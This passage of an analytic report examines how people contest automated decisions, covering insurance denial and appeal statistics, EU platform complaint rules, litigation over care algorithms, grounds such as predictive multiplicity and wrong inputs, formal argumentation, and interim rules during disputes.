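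Respondents given a computer decision-maker were much more likely than those given a human one to call the process unfair and inaccurate, and about 10 percentage points more likely to call it insufficiently transparent. In the benefits case, a third of those given a human decision-maker said they would do nothing, compared with fewer than a quarter of those given a computer. Having a computer decide made people much more likely to say they would appeal, but only slightly more likely to say they would sue on their own. In both cases it made them much more willing to join a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people. Thousands of real claimants in Michigan joined a class action after the state's automated unemployment system wrongly accused them of fraud, and the state paid $20 million to settle it.

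More than three-quarters of people say they would do something if a computer wrongly treated them as a suspected fraudster, but far fewer appeal in practice. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which only one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their health insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal.

One survey asked about jobs and fraud flags and the other about medical bills, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference between imagining an appeal and making one. Telling a researcher that you would appeal takes no effort, and RAND's job scenario makes it clear that the applicant was well qualified. A real patient who gets a denial letter is ill and often doesn't know whether the insurer is right. Many patients also don't know their rights. Only 40% of respondents in the 2023 survey believed they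 could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

RAND's results are better evidence of the difference between the two groups than of how many people would really appeal. They suggest that a computer's involvement makes people more inclined to object, although some legal scholars had feared that claimants wouldn't know whom to blame. This doesn't help people whose letters don't mention a computer.

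### Refusals and appeals in American health insurance

The American figures cover refusals of *prior authorization*, which is the insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient has it, and refusals of *claims*, which are the bills that arrive afterwards. Since March 2026, insurers in most federal programmes have had to publish their prior-authorization rates for the previous year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected these rates from fourteen large insurers. In the table, Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes, and the Marketplace is where individuals buy their own policies.

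| Market | Year | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests, all insurers | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, requests, large insurers | 2025 | 12% | Reporting optional | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, requests, large insurers | 2025 | 14% | Reporting optional | 47% |
| Marketplace, requests, large insurers | 2025 | 18% | Reporting optional | 43% |
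| Marketplace, claims within the insurer's network | 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 37% |

The two Medicare Advantage rows don't establish a trend. The 2025 figures cover only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, and KFF weighted them by enrolment. The 2024 success rate also counts appeals that won only part of what the doctor had asked for. The last row is based on KFF's counts, in which insurers upheld 165,863 of 262,982 refusals, or 63%, although KFF gives the share as 66%.

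Some of the 99.7% of Marketplace refusals that were not appealed could be fixed without an appeal. Of the reasons that insurers gave for refusing claims, 25% were administrative, such as duplicate bills or missing information, only 5% were that the treatment was not medically necessary, and 36% were "other". A clinic that has misspelled a patient's name, for example, can send a corrected bill instead of appealing. If it sends a new bill rather than resubmitting the original, the original still counts as a refusal in the statistics, even after the insurer has paid.

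The share of refusals that people appeal also varies by insurer. KFF found that in Medicare Advantage in 2024, members of CVS Health's plans and their doctors appealed 19.9% of refusals, while those in Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6%. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle a disagreement with the insurer before anyone files an appeal. Across the programme, the share appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, despite a slight fall between 2023 and 2024.

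### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Four out of five appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers' refusals succeed, but that rate doesn't measure how many of all their refusals are wrong, because it covers only the ones patients appealed. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the reviewer overturns 80. Nobody has reviewed the other 900. If a reviewer checked those as well, the share of the 1,000 refusals overturned could be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 were upheld, to 98%, if none were.

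In general, if people appeal a share *a* of refusals and a share *r* of the appeals succeed, the share of all refusals that would fall on review lies somewhere between

*ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*)

For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the share of all refusals that would be overturned on review is between 9% and 98%. The range can be wider for a single insurer. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* reports 2,461 refusals of non-urgent requests, 152 appeals and 147 reversals for one of its Medicare contracts. Although 97% of appeals succeeded, most refusals were not appealed, so the share that would be overturned on review is anywhere from 6% to 99.8%.

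The extremes are unlikely. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the refusals that nobody appealed were probably sounder on average, but many people with strong cases are too ill or busy to appeal. An insurer could estimate how many of the unappealed refusals would be overturned by sending a random sample of them to the same reviewers. In the example, if the reviewers overturned 20 of 100 sampled refusals, the estimate would be 180 for the 900 unappealed refusals and 260 for all 1,000, or 26%.

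A refusal overturned on review was not necessarily a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer could have been right both to refuse the request and then to approve it. The reviewer can also be wrong, as the hypothetical arbiter of the home-care claims was in half of her reversals.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care and the Marketplace have no such automatic review. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers check first appeals more closely. This may help explain why they reverse more of their refusals. If so, a high overturn rate could be partly a sign that internal review works.

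The newest figures are especially hard to interpret because insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals. A 90% overturn rate could be based on ten appeals or ten thousand. An insurer that reports 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

### Review by outsiders

Independent reviewers overturn insurers' refusals at very different rates. Clark's (2026) *Huge Rates of Insurance Denials Get Overturned by Independent Review Experts* reports that reviewers in New York overturned 38% of the refusals that reached them in 2019 and 52.5% in 2025. Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*, a healthcare trade-press article, reports that reviewers in California, New York, Oregon and Washington overturned 46% of 51,236 refusals between 2019 and 2023. When these reviewers overturn a refusal, the insurer must cover the treatment. In Medicare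 Advantage, however, independent reviewers received 165,000 appeals in 2022, and only 3% succeeded, according to the Commonwealth Fund, a health-policy foundation.

This doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers are far more accurate, because different kinds of cases reach the reviewers. Medicare Advantage insurers grant most appeals over treatment requests themselves, and the appeals they reject go to the independent reviewer automatically. Those include many disputes that the patient might never have pursued further, some of them over extras such as dental care. In the state schemes, a case usually reaches the reviewer because somebody persisted after the insurer had refused twice. Few people do. KFF counted at least 5,881 outside appeals on the Marketplace in 2024, about 4% of the refusals that insurers had upheld. Overturn rates also vary with the type of treatment. *Insurance Appeals*,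 a study by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, found that reviewers in the same four states overturned nearly a third of refusals to pay for genetic tests in cancer care.

The number of outside appeals in New York more than doubled, from 4,128 in 2019 to 9,805 in 2025, and the overturn rate also rose. This is surprising because the additional appeals would be expected to include weaker cases and lower the rate. Insurers may have been refusing more requests that they should have approved, doctors may have learned to write better appeals, or reviewers may have become more generous. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, mentions human error, outdated clinical criteria and misconduct by insurers as possible causes of bad refusals. Insurers also adopted more AI over the same years, but the overturn rates alone are not enough to show whether AI or any of these other causes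 contributed to the rise.

### What is known about AI's part in the refusals

State regulators surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states, and 84% reported using AI somewhere in their business, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Among those selling major medical insurance to individuals, 68% were using or exploring AI for prior authorization approvals, though many of them may only have been exploring it. The regulators' own NAIC *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) puts systems already in production at 29% for prior authorization and 62% for processing claims.

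"Using AI" can also mean different things. NORC (2024), a research organisation, distinguishes systems that only do administrative work, systems that decide cases from fixed inputs, and systems that revise their own algorithm as data come in. A program that sorts incoming faxes doesn't affect whether a patient gets her scan, and one that only speeds up approvals doesn't refuse anyone.

The federal statistics don't record whether AI was used in a refusal, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 4.1 million Medicare Advantage refusals involved AI, or whether those refusals are overturned on appeal more often than ones made by people. Since January 2026, the government has also been testing AI in prior authorization for selected services under traditional Medicare in six states. KFF notes that there is little public information about the technology.

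The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group in 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), they allege that the company used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. According to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, had told the publication that nH Predict is a guide to what care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

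The two accounts could both be partly true. Staff may formally make every decision yet follow the program's estimate nearly every time, and a refusal letter would not reveal this. UnitedHealth holds the evidence that could settle the question. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents, granting at least part of what the plaintiffs wanted in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. When the court issued its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) in May, it had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of everyone affected.

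### Complaints against online platforms in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets out most stages of an appeal. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must give the user its reasons. It must also say whether it used automation to find the content or make the decision. A letter informing an American patient of a decision may leave this out.

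Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to a platform about its decision, electronically and free of charge. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so reviewers can consider posts wrongly left up as well as posts wrongly removed. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Small companies are generally exempt from these rules.

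Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any *out-of-court dispute settlement body* that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. She can still go to court. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex. It can charge her at most a nominal fee. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless she clearly acted in bad faith.

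But the body's decision does not bind the platform. The platform has to engage with the procedure in good faith, but it may keep the post down even if it loses, whereas a New York insurer that loses an independent review must follow the decision. The Act tries to compensate by requiring platforms to report publicly how many disputes went to these bodies, how they ended, how long they took and how often the platform carried out the decision, as a share of disputes. That share matters more to users than the overturn rate, because a post stays down if the platform ignores the ruling.

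Overturn rates at these bodies need to be interpreted as carefully as the insurers' rates. Users choose the body and platforms pay for most of the work, so a body known for siding with users might attract more cases. The Act forbids linking a body's pay to the outcome of a dispute, but users can still choose the body they think is most likely to side with them. A body that ruled for the user whenever the platform failed to reply would also report many reversals without having examined the posts.

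### Who contests, and what they get

Many disputes move outside official channels or never had any. In the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues collected, the people directly affected took part in 26, and in 24 of those they had help from public-interest groups, professional bodies, unions or regulators. In the other two, they acted alone. An Air Canada passenger won compensation for bad advice from the airline's chatbot, and a McDonald's customer sued the company, accusing it of recording voiceprints at a drive-through without consent. His lawsuit ended after about two years without a remedy.

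Organisations rarely gave in at once. Most commonly, in 20 of the 43 disputes, they defended the system as the right choice, and in 16 they withheld information about it. Others denied responsibility, played down the harm, tried to block the complaint route, or conceded a little and delayed the rest. The French data-protection authority fined Amazon's logistics company in France €32 million for intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers. The company appealed and continued the monitoring in the meantime.

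Pi and colleagues coded 16 of the disputes as leading the organisation to abandon the system or project, and only 7 as bringing money or restoring what people had lost. A dispute can evidently stop a system without correcting the decisions people were challenging. Several families have sued Character.AI, blaming its chatbots for harm to their children, and the company restricted its service for minors before any of their lawsuits had reached a result.

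Thirteen of the 43 disputes ended in the year they began, although in three of those the people affected won nothing. Sixteen were still going on in 2026. In the quick successes, people could see at once who had harmed them, and the organisation had an alternative ready. When an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades in the United Kingdom in 2020, the government went back to teachers' assessments within days. Stanford's hospital system just as quickly dropped a vaccine-allocation algorithm that had left out frontline doctors. Organisations find it much harder to abandon a system when it has saved them money or they have no replacement.

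### Seven years over home care in Arkansas

The Arkansas dispute went through nearly every stage of an appeal, but not in the usual order. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using a scoring tool called RUGS to set hours of home care under Medicaid, and many disabled and older people lost much of their help. Officials pointed out that some recipients had gained hours, and called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors, who could play favourites.

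Recipients and legal aid groups sued, and the state failed to make them use its own appeal procedure first. The lawsuits forced the state to disclose how the tool worked, which revealed that it assigned too few hours and ignored certain medical conditions. A recipient who had appealed only against her own score could hardly have discovered this, because the fault was in the rules used to score everyone.

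A federal court ruled that the state had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, and a state court invalidated the algorithm in another case. The state restored benefits and made exceptions for individual plaintiffs, but resisted having the system audited or withdrawn. Pi and colleagues found that organisations in other disputes also corrected the decisions of those who complained and left the system unchanged. This takes few resources when few people complain. If the state had restored hours only to the recipients who sued, everyone else with the same condition would have kept receiving too little care.

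In 2019 the state replaced RUGS with another tool, ARIA. The litigation continued until a 2023 settlement required the state to pay damages and explain any future cut in detail. Recipients had needed this kind of notice seven years earlier, in 2016.

A ruling against a system doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In March 2025 a court found Idaho's health department in contempt for delays in carrying out the 2017 settlement, which had also promised care recipients better appeal rights. The court appointed a special master, an official who supervises compliance. Pi and colleagues advise claimants to plan for enforcement from the beginning, as a separate effort that needs its own monitoring and pressure.

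Missouri let people object to a new Medicaid eligibility algorithm before it was used to decide any cases. The state published the algorithm and invited comments. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systemic errors, and the state postponed the launch. When it switched to the new algorithm in October 2024, some people still lost their benefits, but the losses were less severe than in early projections.

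## What evidence can overturn an AI decision

An appeal needs grounds, and many claimants can base theirs only on the explanation in the refusal letter. In an invented case, Karin Holm, a freelance translator, applies for a loan. The bank's model estimates a 0.68 probability that she will repay, but the bank lends only above 0.70. According to her refusal letter, she would have got the loan if her income had been 3,000 higher.

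This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a description of a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. It tells Karin what she could change for next year, but it helps her much less in disputing today's refusal, because it would be true whether the refusal was right or wrong. The bank could send a similar letter to anyone just below the threshold, wherever it set the threshold.

### What an explanation can prove

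Even if someone who earns 3,000 more is practically in Karin's position and the bank should treat them alike, it doesn't follow that the bank was wrong to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues show that when two similar applicants deserve the same decision and get different ones, the model is wrong about one of them, but not necessarily the one it refused. In their counterexample, each person has a true probability between 0 and 1, and the correct rule approves those at 0.5 or above. A faulty model instead approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, so it refuses someone at 0.20 and approves someone just above 0.25. Both should be refused, so the model's mistake was to approve the second person.

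Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants and looked for the smallest change that would have reversed each refusal. One applicant had asked for 1,344 and would have got the loan by asking for 38 more. Asking for more money hardly makes a borrower safer, so something is wrong with this model. Its accuracy on test data was 68%, lower than the 70% it would have scored by approving everybody. This was the most extreme case they found, but even here the explanation doesn't show that the applicant would have repaid.

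There are similar results for two other common methods. LIME estimates whether each input pushes the score up or down near the applicant's own values, and Anchors looks for a set of conditions that almost guarantee the decision. If either method's explanation contradicts common sense, the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant. With LIME, the error may not affect any decision. For example, if the threshold is 0.50, a model that estimates 0.90 where the true value is 0.55 still makes the right decision. Most models make errors somewhere, so showing that such an error exists is not enough to reverse a particular refusal.

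Evidence that is too weak to overturn a decision may still be enough to start a review. Huang and Grote, whose paper doesn't respond to Freiesleben and colleagues, set separate standards of evidence for the two, and their definition of contestability requires only the lower one, for starting a review. The applicant who should have asked for 38 more meets that standard easily.

A counterfactual carries more weight if it names something the decision-maker must not consider. If a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, Huang and Grote think this alone may be enough to contest the rejection. In other cases the applicant has to prove more. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests in automated hiring. A counterfactual might show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would also have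 to show that his illness caused the poor result and was irrelevant to the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs supporting the last point, which another applicant with the same counterfactual might not have.

Ruling out discrimination also requires checking many counterfactuals. A model might reject a nonwhite woman but accept her if she were a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. If *k* characteristics can be switched, alone or in combination, there are 2*ᵏ* − 1 counterfactuals, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. The bank chooses which one goes in the letter, so it can truthfully mention income and leave out a counterfactual that would embarrass it.

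*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) would put more of the burden on the bank. It distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision was made, from a justification, which shows that the decision was acceptable under the relevant rules. If a bank explains that it considered an applicant's age when refusing a loan, it may only have admitted to breaking anti-discrimination law. To justify the refusal, it would have to point to a permissible policy, such as requiring borrowers to finish repaying before they retire.

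### Three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence can overturn an AI decision, while explanations can't. One is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models disagree about the same person. When a bank trains a model, it makes choices that the data don't settle, such as the type of model, its settings and the random number that starts the training. Other reasonable choices would have produced models with about the same overall accuracy but different decisions on some applicants.

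Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 40 would lend to Karin while 60 would refuse. If lending is the correct decision on her data, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusing is correct, 40 are. Either way, at least 40% are wrong. In general, the probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her is at least

min(share that would lend, share that would refuse)

This formula can mislead an arbiter because it describes a randomly drawn model, while Karin is disputing a refusal by a specific one. If 95 of the 100 models would approve her loan, the formula gives only 5%, although the refusal now looks much worse. The arbiter should instead ask how many of the equally good models would approve her. If 40 of the 100 would, the refusal depended partly on arbitrary choices, but most of the models still support it. That seems a good reason to have a person examine the case, but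 a weak one for granting the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity as a possible ground for reversal unless the bank has good reason to think its model is superior.

The size of the disagreement matters too. If the estimates all lie between 0.68 and 0.72, Karin is a borderline case whichever model the bank uses. If they range from 0.30 to 0.90, the bank probably has too little data on people like her, and the arbiter has more reason to set the model aside.

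Another ground is an *incorrect feature value*, or wrong input. Karin asks for her file and finds an unpaid debt that belongs to another Karin Holm. She has to prove that the entry is wrong and that the model would have approved her without it, so a misspelled street name wouldn't help. If the bank removes the debt, reruns the model and gets 0.74, it can hardly go on refusing, because it would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. Ruth Hale's outdated care form was an error of this kind.

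The letter about income would not have led Karin to the debt. Huang and Grote make this point with the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her recorded debts are too high for her income. If her letter happens to give the debt-to-income ratio she needed, she can work out that she already meets it. But errors can occur anywhere in a file, and nobody can choose in advance the counterfactual that will expose them. It is easier and more reliable to show people the file and ask whether it is correct.

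The remaining ground is *overruling evidence*, which concerns facts that the model doesn't take into account. Radiologists have it when they consult earlier images that the AI has not seen. Suppose Karin's file is correct after all, but she has just signed a two-year contract with a publisher, and the bank's model has no input for future contracts. If *X* stands for the model's inputs, *E* for the new facts and *τ* for the threshold, *E* overrules the refusal when

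P(repays | *X*) ≤ *τ* but P(repays | *X*, *E*) > *τ*

With the contract, her probability might rise from 0.68 to 0.80. The refusal was correct on the bank's data but is wrong given everything known now. Freiesleben and colleagues derive this ground from the principle of total evidence, an idea from the philosophy of science that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

They also offer a proof that a decision-maker with the best possible models makes no more wrong decisions, on average, when it uses more evidence. As stated, this holds in general only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 0.72 probability of repaying. A bank with a threshold of 0.70 lends to all of them, and 56 default. New evidence then splits them into 100 people at 0.75 and 100 at 0.69. The bank lends to the first group, of whom 25 default, and refuses the second, of whom 69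 would have repaid, so wrong decisions rise from 56 to 94. The bank is still slightly better off by its own standards, because a threshold of 0.70 implies that a default is more than twice as bad as a lost good customer. But the 69 applicants who would have repaid are worse off, so more evidence doesn't always benefit applicants.

In practice, the bank has no model that includes publishing contracts, so nobody can calculate the 0.80, and Karin has to persuade someone that the contract matters enough. She will naturally submit the contract and not mention the client who has just dropped her. The proof assumes that the decision-maker has the same extra information about everyone, but evidence in an appeal is usually one-sided, so an arbiter should at least ask what else has changed.

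Counterfactuals can help people find overruling evidence. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan, Yaojun, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the prediction would have been different if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned a link between vegan diets and iron deficiency, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. But thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction might be correct even if the pattern doesn't apply. The example supports Huang and Grote's warning that a layperson may need a good deal of expert knowledge to use a counterfactual.

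### Whose standards apply and who has the evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues see it as an advantage that all three grounds hold the bank to its own standards, because most disputes never reach a court and a bank will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own policy. This works best when both sides want the same thing, as in Karin's case, where she intends to repay and the bank wants customers who repay. Many real disputes are more hostile, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate in those cases.

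The bank's standards also offer little protection against discrimination. If past discrimination shaped the data, the data may support a refusal, and the applicant then needs a standard from outside the bank, such as the law, to challenge it. Huang and Grote's cases are an important addition because an applicant could have a strong complaint about race without any of the three grounds.

Some of this evidence is much easier for an ordinary applicant to get than the rest. Karin already has her contract, and the bank can cheaply send her a copy of her file. But she can't produce a hundred comparable models, and a bank that trained them for her could pick ones that agreed with the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the comparison models drawn at random, without regard to the applicant's data. They concede that all this may be expensive and may expose trade secrets, but question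 whether an organisation should automate decisions at all if it can't support people who contest them. That is reasonable for a mortgage, but training a hundred models over one deleted comment seems excessive. Showing people their data and accepting new documents would be a sensible minimum.

Both papers also propose letting people query the model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this what-if access and want it mainly so that applicants can test corrected data. Huang and Grote want applicants to check their own suspicions, for example about a personality test. Both papers would limit the number of queries, because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. Applicants therefore need to choose their questions well. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows all her habits but not which one is relevant.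 They suggest case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, who could help applicants work out what to ask. Case workers cost money, though. Another problem is that people who learn how a model works can tailor their next application to it, and Huang and Grote note that the people best placed to do this are often already privileged.

### Claims and attacks

Once both sides have submitted evidence, somebody has to decide whether the refusal is still justified. *Formal argumentation* is a branch of AI research that represents a dispute as a set of claims and a record of which claims attack which others. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that it is ideally suited to contestable AI. They think contestable AI requires systems to exchange explanations with people or other machines and to revise their decision-making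 after a successful challenge.

The decision rule can be quite simple. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) sets out a cautious version called grounded semantics. A set of claims defends a claim if it contains a counterattack against each of that claim's attackers. The procedure starts with an empty set:

1. Accept every claim that nothing attacks.
2. Add every claim that the accepted claims defend.
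3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

Karin's dispute over the debt might begin with three claims:

- *a*: the bank should refuse the loan, because Karin has an unpaid debt;
- *b*: the debt belongs to someone else, which attacks *a*;
- *c*: the debt is registered under Karin's tax number, which attacks *b*.

Nothing attacks *c*, so the procedure accepts it. Because *c* attacks *b*, it defends *a*. The procedure therefore accepts *a* next, and the refusal stands. Karin then produces a letter in which the registry admits that a clerk typed the wrong number. This new claim, *d*, attacks *c*. The procedure now accepts *d*, then *b*, and rejects *a*. Karin wins without attacking the refusal a second time, because she removed the claim that protected it.

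If two claims attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, the procedure accepts neither. A protocol then needs another rule, for example that the bank has to prove its case or that stronger claims beat weaker ones. Dignum and colleagues propose the second rule, with bare assertions as the weakest arguments and arguments based on the data the system used, such as the age on an identity card, as the strongest. The bank can open with a bare assertion that it should reject the loan, and the applicant can answer with a bare denial, which forces the bank to give a reason. The bank might reply that she is too old for a youth loan because she is over 18, and she might invoke an exception for unemployed people under 25. The dialogue ends when one side has no strong enough reply.

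That ranking could work against people like Karin, who complain that the data are wrong. Dignum and colleagues allow challenges to factual errors, but the protocol would still have to state what kind of document outweighs the bank's own record. They also say that computer-aided arbitration would need a strict list of permitted arguments and evidence, and that people might contest the list. There is a related problem with Algocate, an earlier tool that Henin and Le Métayer designed in 2021 to generate evidence for and against a decision. Few banks could provide either of the things that Freiesleben and colleagues say it requires: a complete logical statement of the decision-maker's norms and a ranking of the arguments.

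Language models might reduce the work of translating a dispute into this form. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes that a language model generate the claims and attacks, and that a formal program then work out which claims are acceptable. The program's result is easy to check, but an error by the language model can still decide the case. If the language model misses that the registry's letter attacks *c*, the program will correctly calculate from this incomplete input that Karin loses. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) calls reliable extraction of arguments a core bottleneck. It also warns that users may supply misleading evidence, and suggests restricting who can contribute or giving more weight to trusted sources. Either safeguard could easily favour the bank over an applicant.

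It seems that nobody has yet tested formal argumentation with people disputing a real decision about themselves. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) had people argue with an AI assistant over whether an imaginary venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated the assistant's argument and picked one of three ready-made counterarguments. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed data from 184, but the participants had nothing at stake, and picking a ready-made counterargument is much easier than building a case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) tested a related system on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The system was highly competitive with other methods, and the paper reports that corrections through contestation could improve it further, but it leaves user studies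 to future work. Formal argumentation sets out a dispute clearly, but there is little evidence so far that it helps the right side win.

### What to record when the decision is made

None of these grounds is much use if the bank can't reconstruct what happened. By the time Karin appeals, it may have updated her file, replaced the model and moved the threshold, and a fresh run would then answer a different question. A later review needs a record of:

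- the inputs exactly as the model received them, with the source of each, so that Karin can trace the debt to the registry;
- the model version, with its training data and settings, so that someone can rerun the decision or train comparable models;
- the rules in force that day, including the threshold of 0.70 and any policy that could override the score;
- the score itself, because 0.68 and 0.20 lead to the same refusal but to very different disputes;
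- the reasons of anyone who reviewed the decision, including which evidence they accepted or rejected.

The people in the dispute must also be able to use the record. Moreira and colleagues judge traceability by whether outsiders can audit the logs, how detailed and transparent the logs are, how long the organisation keeps them, and whether they track errors. In their example, a hospital system that reads chest X-rays logs every prediction and explanation, but only IT staff can open the logs. The researchers give the system 6 out of 10 for traceability, which seems generous when neither the patient nor the radiologist can see the evidence. They rate wider access as only moderately feasible because of patients' privacy. How long the logs last matters just as much, because users of large platforms in the EU have at least six months to complain. If a platform deleted its logs after three months,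 the evidence would be gone before some users had complained.

Without the reviewer's reasons, a reversal is hard to learn from, because it could mean either that the original decision was a mistake or that a document arrived late. If reviewers recorded why they reversed each decision, the organisation would know what to fix. After a wrong input, it could check other files from the same source. If it kept reversing decisions because of the same kind of new evidence, it could ask for that evidence on the application form. Organisations may still be most tempted to leave out the reasons, because reasons take time to write and can be used against the organisation.

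## Which decision stands while the dispute is open

Gathering evidence and reaching a ruling take time, and until then some decision has to apply. Interim rules take four basic forms:

- The AI decision takes effect at once and the review comes later. A platform removes a post, and the post stays down while the user complains.
- Nothing happens until the review. A screening programme sends a woman no result while a panel discusses her mammogram.
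- The earlier state continues. Ruth Hale keeps her aide until the panel rules.
- A safe fallback takes over. A car brakes when its safety software detects an obstacle that the driving model has missed.

Continuing the earlier state during a dispute requires action when an arrangement expires by itself. If Ruth's insurer approves her care for one year at a time, her care ends with the old approval unless somebody extends it. Continuing the earlier state protects Ruth, but it doesn't help a neighbour with the same needs who is applying for the first time, because the neighbour's earlier state is no care.

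### The break-even rule

In an invented case, a benefits office's AI system decides that a tenant no longer qualifies for her 500 a month. She objects, and the review takes a month. If the system is right, another month's payment wastes 500. If it is wrong and the office stops paying, she loses her flat, which costs her 10,000. Let *p* be the chance that the decision is wrong, *W* the cost of needless waiting and *A* the cost of wrongly acting. The expected costs are:

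- if the office acts now: *p* × *A*
- if it holds the decision: (1 − *p*) × *W*

Holding is cheaper when

*p* > *W* / (*A* + *W*)

which here is 500/10,500, or 4.8%. The office should keep paying unless it is more than 95% sure that the system is right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 such decisions are wrong. Stopping all the payments at once costs 1,000,000 in lost flats, while holding all the decisions costs 450,000 in unnecessary payments. If only 20 are wrong, stopping costs 200,000 and holding costs 490,000.

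An objection is evidence about *p*. Most appeals in Medicare Advantage succeed, and although a reversal doesn't always mean the refusal was a mistake, an appealed refusal is probably wrong far more than 4.8% of the time. This is a reason to hold disputed decisions even where holding every decision would cost too much.

The rule works badly when the harm is irreversible. If the tenant wins after a month, the office can send her the missing 500, but it can't return a flat that somebody else now occupies. So the interim decision has settled the most important part of the case, whatever the panel rules. Setting *A* very high pushes the threshold towards zero, which helps only if waiting is harmless. When a system recommends taking a child away from her parents, both acting and waiting can do permanent damage, and the rule's result depends on numbers that nobody can justify. An option that keeps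 both outcomes possible is better. For example, the benefits office could pay the landlord directly until the ruling.

The rule also adds up losses that fall on different people. An office that counts only its own money sets *A* at zero, so its threshold is 100% and it never waits. A tenant who counts only her own losses sets *W* at zero and wants every decision held. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so somebody other than the office should set the interim rule and decide how much 500 of public money matters compared with a home. The office can also shift the cost of waiting by reclaiming the extra payment from tenants who lose, which would save money but might deter tenants with good cases.

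### Benefits that continue until a hearing

In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the US Supreme Court held that due process required New York City to keep paying welfare recipients until after a hearing. The city had been stopping payments first and offering a full hearing afterwards. The Court reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits. It accepted that the city would pay some people who turned out to be ineligible, and that it might never recover the money.

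Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. These considerations resemble *A*, *p* and *W*, although the Court didn't put numbers on them.

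Continuing benefits during an appeal works best when an agency makes mistakes one at a time. When a new algorithm cuts thousands of people's care at once, each of them has to understand the letter and object before the deadline to keep their benefits. The Oregon injunction that restored the earlier home-care algorithm avoided this problem by protecting even people who had never filed anything.

### Software that may queue a case but not reject it

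Some designers now build the interim rule into the software. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for deciding which households should get humanitarian aid first. The software ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". A person makes the decisions and can veto the ranking, change the weights behind it and ask for the reasons, so an unfavourable score has no effect until someone has reviewed the case.

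A rule against automated rejection prevents wrongful automated refusals, but a household far down a queue can still end up without aid. Nowak cites figures showing that humanitarian appeals for 2025 received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion they requested. If the money reaches only the first quarter of a queue, the households at the end get nothing. They may not get a refusal letter either, which leaves them with no decision to appeal. The rule therefore also needs a deadline for a person to decide and a notice to anyone who is refused.

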